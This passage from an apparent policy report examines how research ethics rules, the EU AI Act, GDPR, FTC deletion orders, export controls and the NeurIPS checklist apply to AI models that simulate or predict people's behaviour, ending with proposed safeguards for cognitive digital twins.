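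The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises the US health secretary, thinks such exemptions have become too generous. Its *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) argues that much AI research follows the rules without adequately protecting people, because researchers can combine data sets to identify someone who is not named in any of them. The committee also asks whether AI lets researchers create "virtual subjects" and study them without the duties they would owe to real ones. It accepts that exemptions balance people's control over their data against the value of new knowledge. If researchers needed new consent from everyone in an old data set, many useful and harmless studies would never happen.

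The Common Rule requires agencies to re-examine what counts as identifiable at least every four years, and SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, said in 2022 that this review was overdue. The rule's exemption for secondary research on publicly available data leaves open whether a leaked file qualifies, so a researcher who found an exposed database online could try to argue that it does.

The rule exempts brief, harmless experiments on behaviour, such as an online game, but not if they deceive participants who haven't agreed in advance to be misled. A federally funded American team that wanted to repeat the Zurich trial would therefore have had to persuade a board to waive consent.

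### Harms that boards leave out

Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), an institutional review board weighing a study's risks against its benefits should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. A national commission recommended this rule in the 1970s. When the Department of Health and Human Services asked for comments, a few people called the rule unclear and wanted it removed, and a few others supported it. The department kept it and advised boards to consider only the risks and benefits of conducting the study.

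SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) gives a fuller reason: long-range effects are speculative and often depend on a chain of other events. Its example is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenage offenders. A board should consider whether the results would stigmatise these families, which would be a direct effect, but not whether politicians might later use the results to justify putting such families under surveillance. Boards already face complaints that they interfere in matters beyond their expertise, and they would probably predict politics badly.

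This is a good reason to ignore remote possibilities, but a weaker one when the researchers can see the danger. Kosinski and colleagues warned of misuse in their paper on Facebook likes, as did Ye and colleagues in theirs on Chiron. PRIMR's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research* discusses the same problem in the case of a 2017 study that claimed to recognise sexual orientation from faces. Critics feared that repressive governments would use the technique, but under the instruction a board would have had to leave that risk out of its decision.

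SACHRP objects that the rules are also lopsided, because a board may count the importance of the knowledge society will gain but not the harm society may suffer when somebody applies it. The University of Nevada, Reno's *370. Assessing Reasonableness of Risks in Relation to Benefits* tells its board not to count long-range effects as benefits either. That is more consistent, but it does not protect the people a model might harm.

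The instruction not to consider long-range effects may let boards consider more than they do. If a department plans to publish its training records, the study directly endangers its volunteers. If it plans to publish the model's weights, harm depends on someone else misusing them, so most boards would probably treat that harm as long-range. But the researchers themselves release the weights, and a board could reasonably ask them to justify doing so. This is hard to assess because a board normally reviews a study before the model exists, when nobody knows how well it will work.

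Funders may be better placed to ask about harm to society. SACHRP recommends that the health department consider harms to groups when deciding which AI projects to fund. It cites, as a useful example, a university scheme that makes ethical reflection a condition of research funding. A funder could also require a second check before release. This would add work for every applicant, so it makes most sense for projects that aim to predict or change the behaviour of particular people.

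### What the EU's AI Act exempts and bans

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act has two research exemptions. One covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not tests in real-world conditions.

Both would protect the department while it compared its model's predictions with its volunteers' answers, but not a company that used the model to choose messages for its customers, even if the company had downloaded the weights from a page marked "research only". It is less clear whether they would protect a university that tested the model on an online forum without its members' knowledge. This would be a real-world test, but the university could still argue that it had built the system solely for science.

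Two of the outright bans in Article 5 cover AI that distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The first applies when the AI uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The second applies when it exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The entries in the table are judgements about how these bans would apply, not court rulings.

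| Use of a behaviour model | Would Article 5 ban it? |
|---|---|
| A campaign picks the most persuasive of 100 honest leaflets about a tax | Probably not, since readers can still make an informed decision |
| A gang picks the scam letter most likely to cost pensioners their savings | Probably yes |
| A casino sends offers to the people whose posts seem most anxious | Uncertain. Anxiety is not on the list of vulnerabilities unless it amounts to a disability, though the offers might count as manipulative |
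| Police predict from personality scores alone that somebody will commit a crime | Yes, under a separate ban |
| An intelligence agency profiles foreign politicians | No, if it uses the system only for national security, which the Act leaves out |

The requirement of significant harm sensibly keeps ordinary advertising and politics legal, but it makes the bans hard to apply to a message that does a little harm to each of a million people. Investigators would also have to discover that somebody had used a model, and they can't tell from a letter how its sender chose the wording.

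The Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation have applied since February 2025. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select staff, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying most of these duties until as late as December 2027, and EU legislators negotiated over the delay in 2026. The proposal did not change the bans, so the delay would affect a company that scores job applicants more than one that tests advertisements.

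### Sensitive guesses and data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to information about health, sexual orientation, political opinions and several other subjects. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this includes information that reveals such things only indirectly. A company that uses Facebook likes to work out who is gay therefore can't defend itself by saying that users never stated their sexuality. Many personality traits, such as openness to experience, don't get this extra protection, although a score for depression would probably count as health data.

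Researchers have more freedom than companies that make decisions about customers. They can often reuse data collected for another purpose, and they can refuse to delete a person's record if deletion would seriously damage the research. In return, they must use safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. The legal concept of research is broad enough to include privately funded work, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed clarifying that research may also serve a commercial interest. A simulation company could benefit from this while developing a model, but selling scores for individual customers would be much harder to describe as research.

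Data protection rights are also hard to apply to models of people. Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, imagine a patient, Diego, whose clinic simulates how he would react to different treatments. He may have agreed to let the clinic use his records without realising that it would rehearse conversations with a simulation of him. He could correct a wrong date of birth, but it is hard to see how he would correct a long list of numbers from which the model infers that he avoids conflict.

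### Orders to delete an algorithm

In December 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the Facebook data from Aleksandr Kogan's app and anything derived even partly from that data, including algorithms and equations. Kogan and the company's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, accepted similar terms in settlements.

By then Cambridge Analytica had been bankrupt for more than a year, so the order mattered mainly as a precedent. Its phrase "even in part" sets a demanding standard. There is no sign that Ye and colleagues obtained Chiron's few myPersonality records unlawfully, but if they had, an order with the same wording would cover the whole model. The threat of such an order gives developers a strong reason to check where their data came from, but enforcing one could destroy years of legitimate work over a few unlawfully obtained records.

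Such an order is much less useful against copied weights, because it binds only the people and companies it names and those acting with them. The FTC would generally need a separate case against a stranger who has a copy. It can also have a company contact third parties. Its 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, over face recognition required the company to tell third parties to delete the images and any algorithms made from them. This works when the company knows who received a copy, so it might have worked for the research groups that Meta approved for LLaMA, but not for people who downloaded the torrent. The FTC also generally has no authority over non-profit universities.

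European regulators have somewhat broader powers. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a regulator can order a model deleted if its developer used personal data unlawfully. The board also expects a company that adopts another developer's model to check how that developer obtained the data. A regulator that knew of a copied model could therefore question a German advertiser about it even if the original developer was in another country.

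### Export controls and dual-use research

US export rules have come close to covering model weights, but only those of the largest systems. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department announced controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In May 2025 it said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

Human-behaviour models would have fallen far below the threshold. OdysSim's midtraining took roughly 200,000 times fewer operations. Its base model, Qwen3, had already learned from about 36 trillion tokens, but even that comes to only

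6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is still nearly 60 times below the threshold. The rule also exempted open-weight models, and American export law generally doesn't apply to software already published without restrictions. A laboratory that withholds its weights may still need a licence to send them to an organisation on the government's list of restricted parties, whatever the model's size.

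The EU controls exports by purpose as well as by technical features. Its 2021 regulation on dual-use goods can require a licence for cyber-surveillance products that are not on its control list, if they may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. A product designed to read people's messages covertly and predict who will protest might need a licence. A general model of survey answers almost certainly would not, although a security service could adapt it for the same purpose.

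The American government's policy on dual-use research of concern covers biology, especially dangerous microbes and toxins. The revision that the White House ordered in May 2025 also concerned biological research. A psychologist who builds a model of persuasion therefore has no equivalent review to go through, even though the model could help both doctors and manipulators. A broad new system would be hard to justify, since much of psychology could help somebody manipulate others, but universities could require a review for the few projects that train a model to choose messages for particular people.

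### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS requires every paper to include a checklist of 16 questions, and rejects papers without one before review. One question is whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse. The guidelines for this question suggest usage rules, restricted access or safety filters. Authors can answer yes, no or not applicable, and should add a sentence or two of justification. Other questions cover harm to society and approval by an ethics board. Under the checklist's guidelines, authors who release new data should discuss whether and how the people concerned consented.

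Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, answered "not applicable" to the questions about safeguards, harm to society and ethics approval. Their study used 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures was the odd one out. Such judgements are of little use to a fraudster, so the answer seems right. But their only explanation for the safeguards answer was that they had used existing models and behavioural data, and somebody who trained a model to select scam victims from old data could give the same explanation.

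*PrivacySim* is closer to a simulation of real people, but every answer on the form in its preprint still reads "TODO". The final version may answer every question well. The preprint still illustrates a problem of timing, because the paper was public and announced the release of its data before the form was complete.

Reviewers can ask for a better answer, and the conference publishes the checklist with the paper, but an honest "no" is generally not a ground for rejection. This encourages authors to admit weaknesses, but it also makes the form more a prompt to think than a condition of release. Reviewers can't easily check whether a laboratory vets applicants as it claims, and rejecting a paper does not remove the model's weights from Hugging Face.

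A conference could make the same question more useful by asking authors to state who will be able to download each part of the project and how they would respond to misuse. It could also ask for the answers before the weights go online. Authors could ignore this and post a preprint, but those who want the prestige of a NeurIPS paper would have a reason to wait.

### Simulations that are not research

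Many simulations of people will never reach an ethics board or a conference because nobody does them as research. A clinic may simulate a patient to plan his treatment, and an employer may simulate its staff to see who will resign. Bonagiri and colleagues point out that institutions can learn from such simulations while avoiding the duties that come with experiments on real people. This gap is serious in the United States, where the Common Rule defines research as work designed to produce generalisable knowledge, because an employer who only wants to know whether one designer is about to resign isn't seeking generalisable knowledge.

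One paper defines a cognitive digital twin as a regularly updated model of a particular person's mind, used to predict or simulate that person or to act in their name. It argues that existing law mostly regulates data, decisions and actions, whereas the harm may begin earlier, for example when a therapist starts to trust the model's account of a patient more than the patient's own. It proposes ten requirements for high-risk twins.

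| Requirement | What it would mean in Diego's case or a similar one |
|---|---|
| Layered consent | Diego can allow his clinic to use his records but refuse simulation |
| Limits on purpose | The clinic can't pass the model to his insurer |
| Tests of validity | The developer shows that the model measures what it claims to |
| Audit logs | An investigator can find out whether a prediction changed his treatment |
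| Labels | A colleague can tell whether a message came from a person or her twin |
| A way to object | Diego can dispute a prediction without proving it technically wrong |
| Retirement | The clinic stops using a model that is out of date or unwanted |
| Independent review | Somebody outside the project examines risky simulations |
| Access and refusal | People can benefit from useful twins, or decline one and still get care |
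| Limits on power | A large company can't send thousands of twins to negotiate with its workers |

The tests of validity are among the most useful ideas because predictive accuracy does not show whether a model has the right explanation. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a system that correctly predicts missed appointments but labels the patients as unmotivated, when the real cause is unreliable transport. Avitan and Golan had 20 computer models compete to predict answers that one of the 20 had produced. Even when the models had millions of answers to learn from, the one that had produced them came first less than 80% of the time. A twin could likewise predict Diego's behaviour well and still be wrong about his reasons.

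The audit logs would also help people use existing laws. Luo and colleagues explain that under American discrimination law, a claimant must be able to trace a decision to somebody. If a city council relies on a simulation with undisclosed assumptions, the developer, the officials who commissioned it and the council can all blame one another. A record of who chose the scenarios would help a court begin to work out who was responsible.

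The proposal offers less protection against leaks. A hospital can keep logs and retire a model that runs on its own computers, but a fraudster with downloaded weights will do neither. Bonagiri and colleagues recognise that outsiders can build what they call shadow twins, which model people without their knowledge, and that safeguards inside a product won't stop them. They don't name a regulator to enforce the ten requirements or set penalties for breaking them.

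Their definition of high risk is also very wide. It includes any twin used by an institution rather than by the person it models. A shop that models one customer's tastes in detail might need the same ten measures as a psychiatric clinic. Small organisations could not afford this, and reviewers would have less time for dangerous cases. It would be better to begin with clinics, employers and public agencies, because patients, workers and benefit claimants often can't refuse. These institutions are also easier for a regulator to find than an anonymous user with a copy of the weights.
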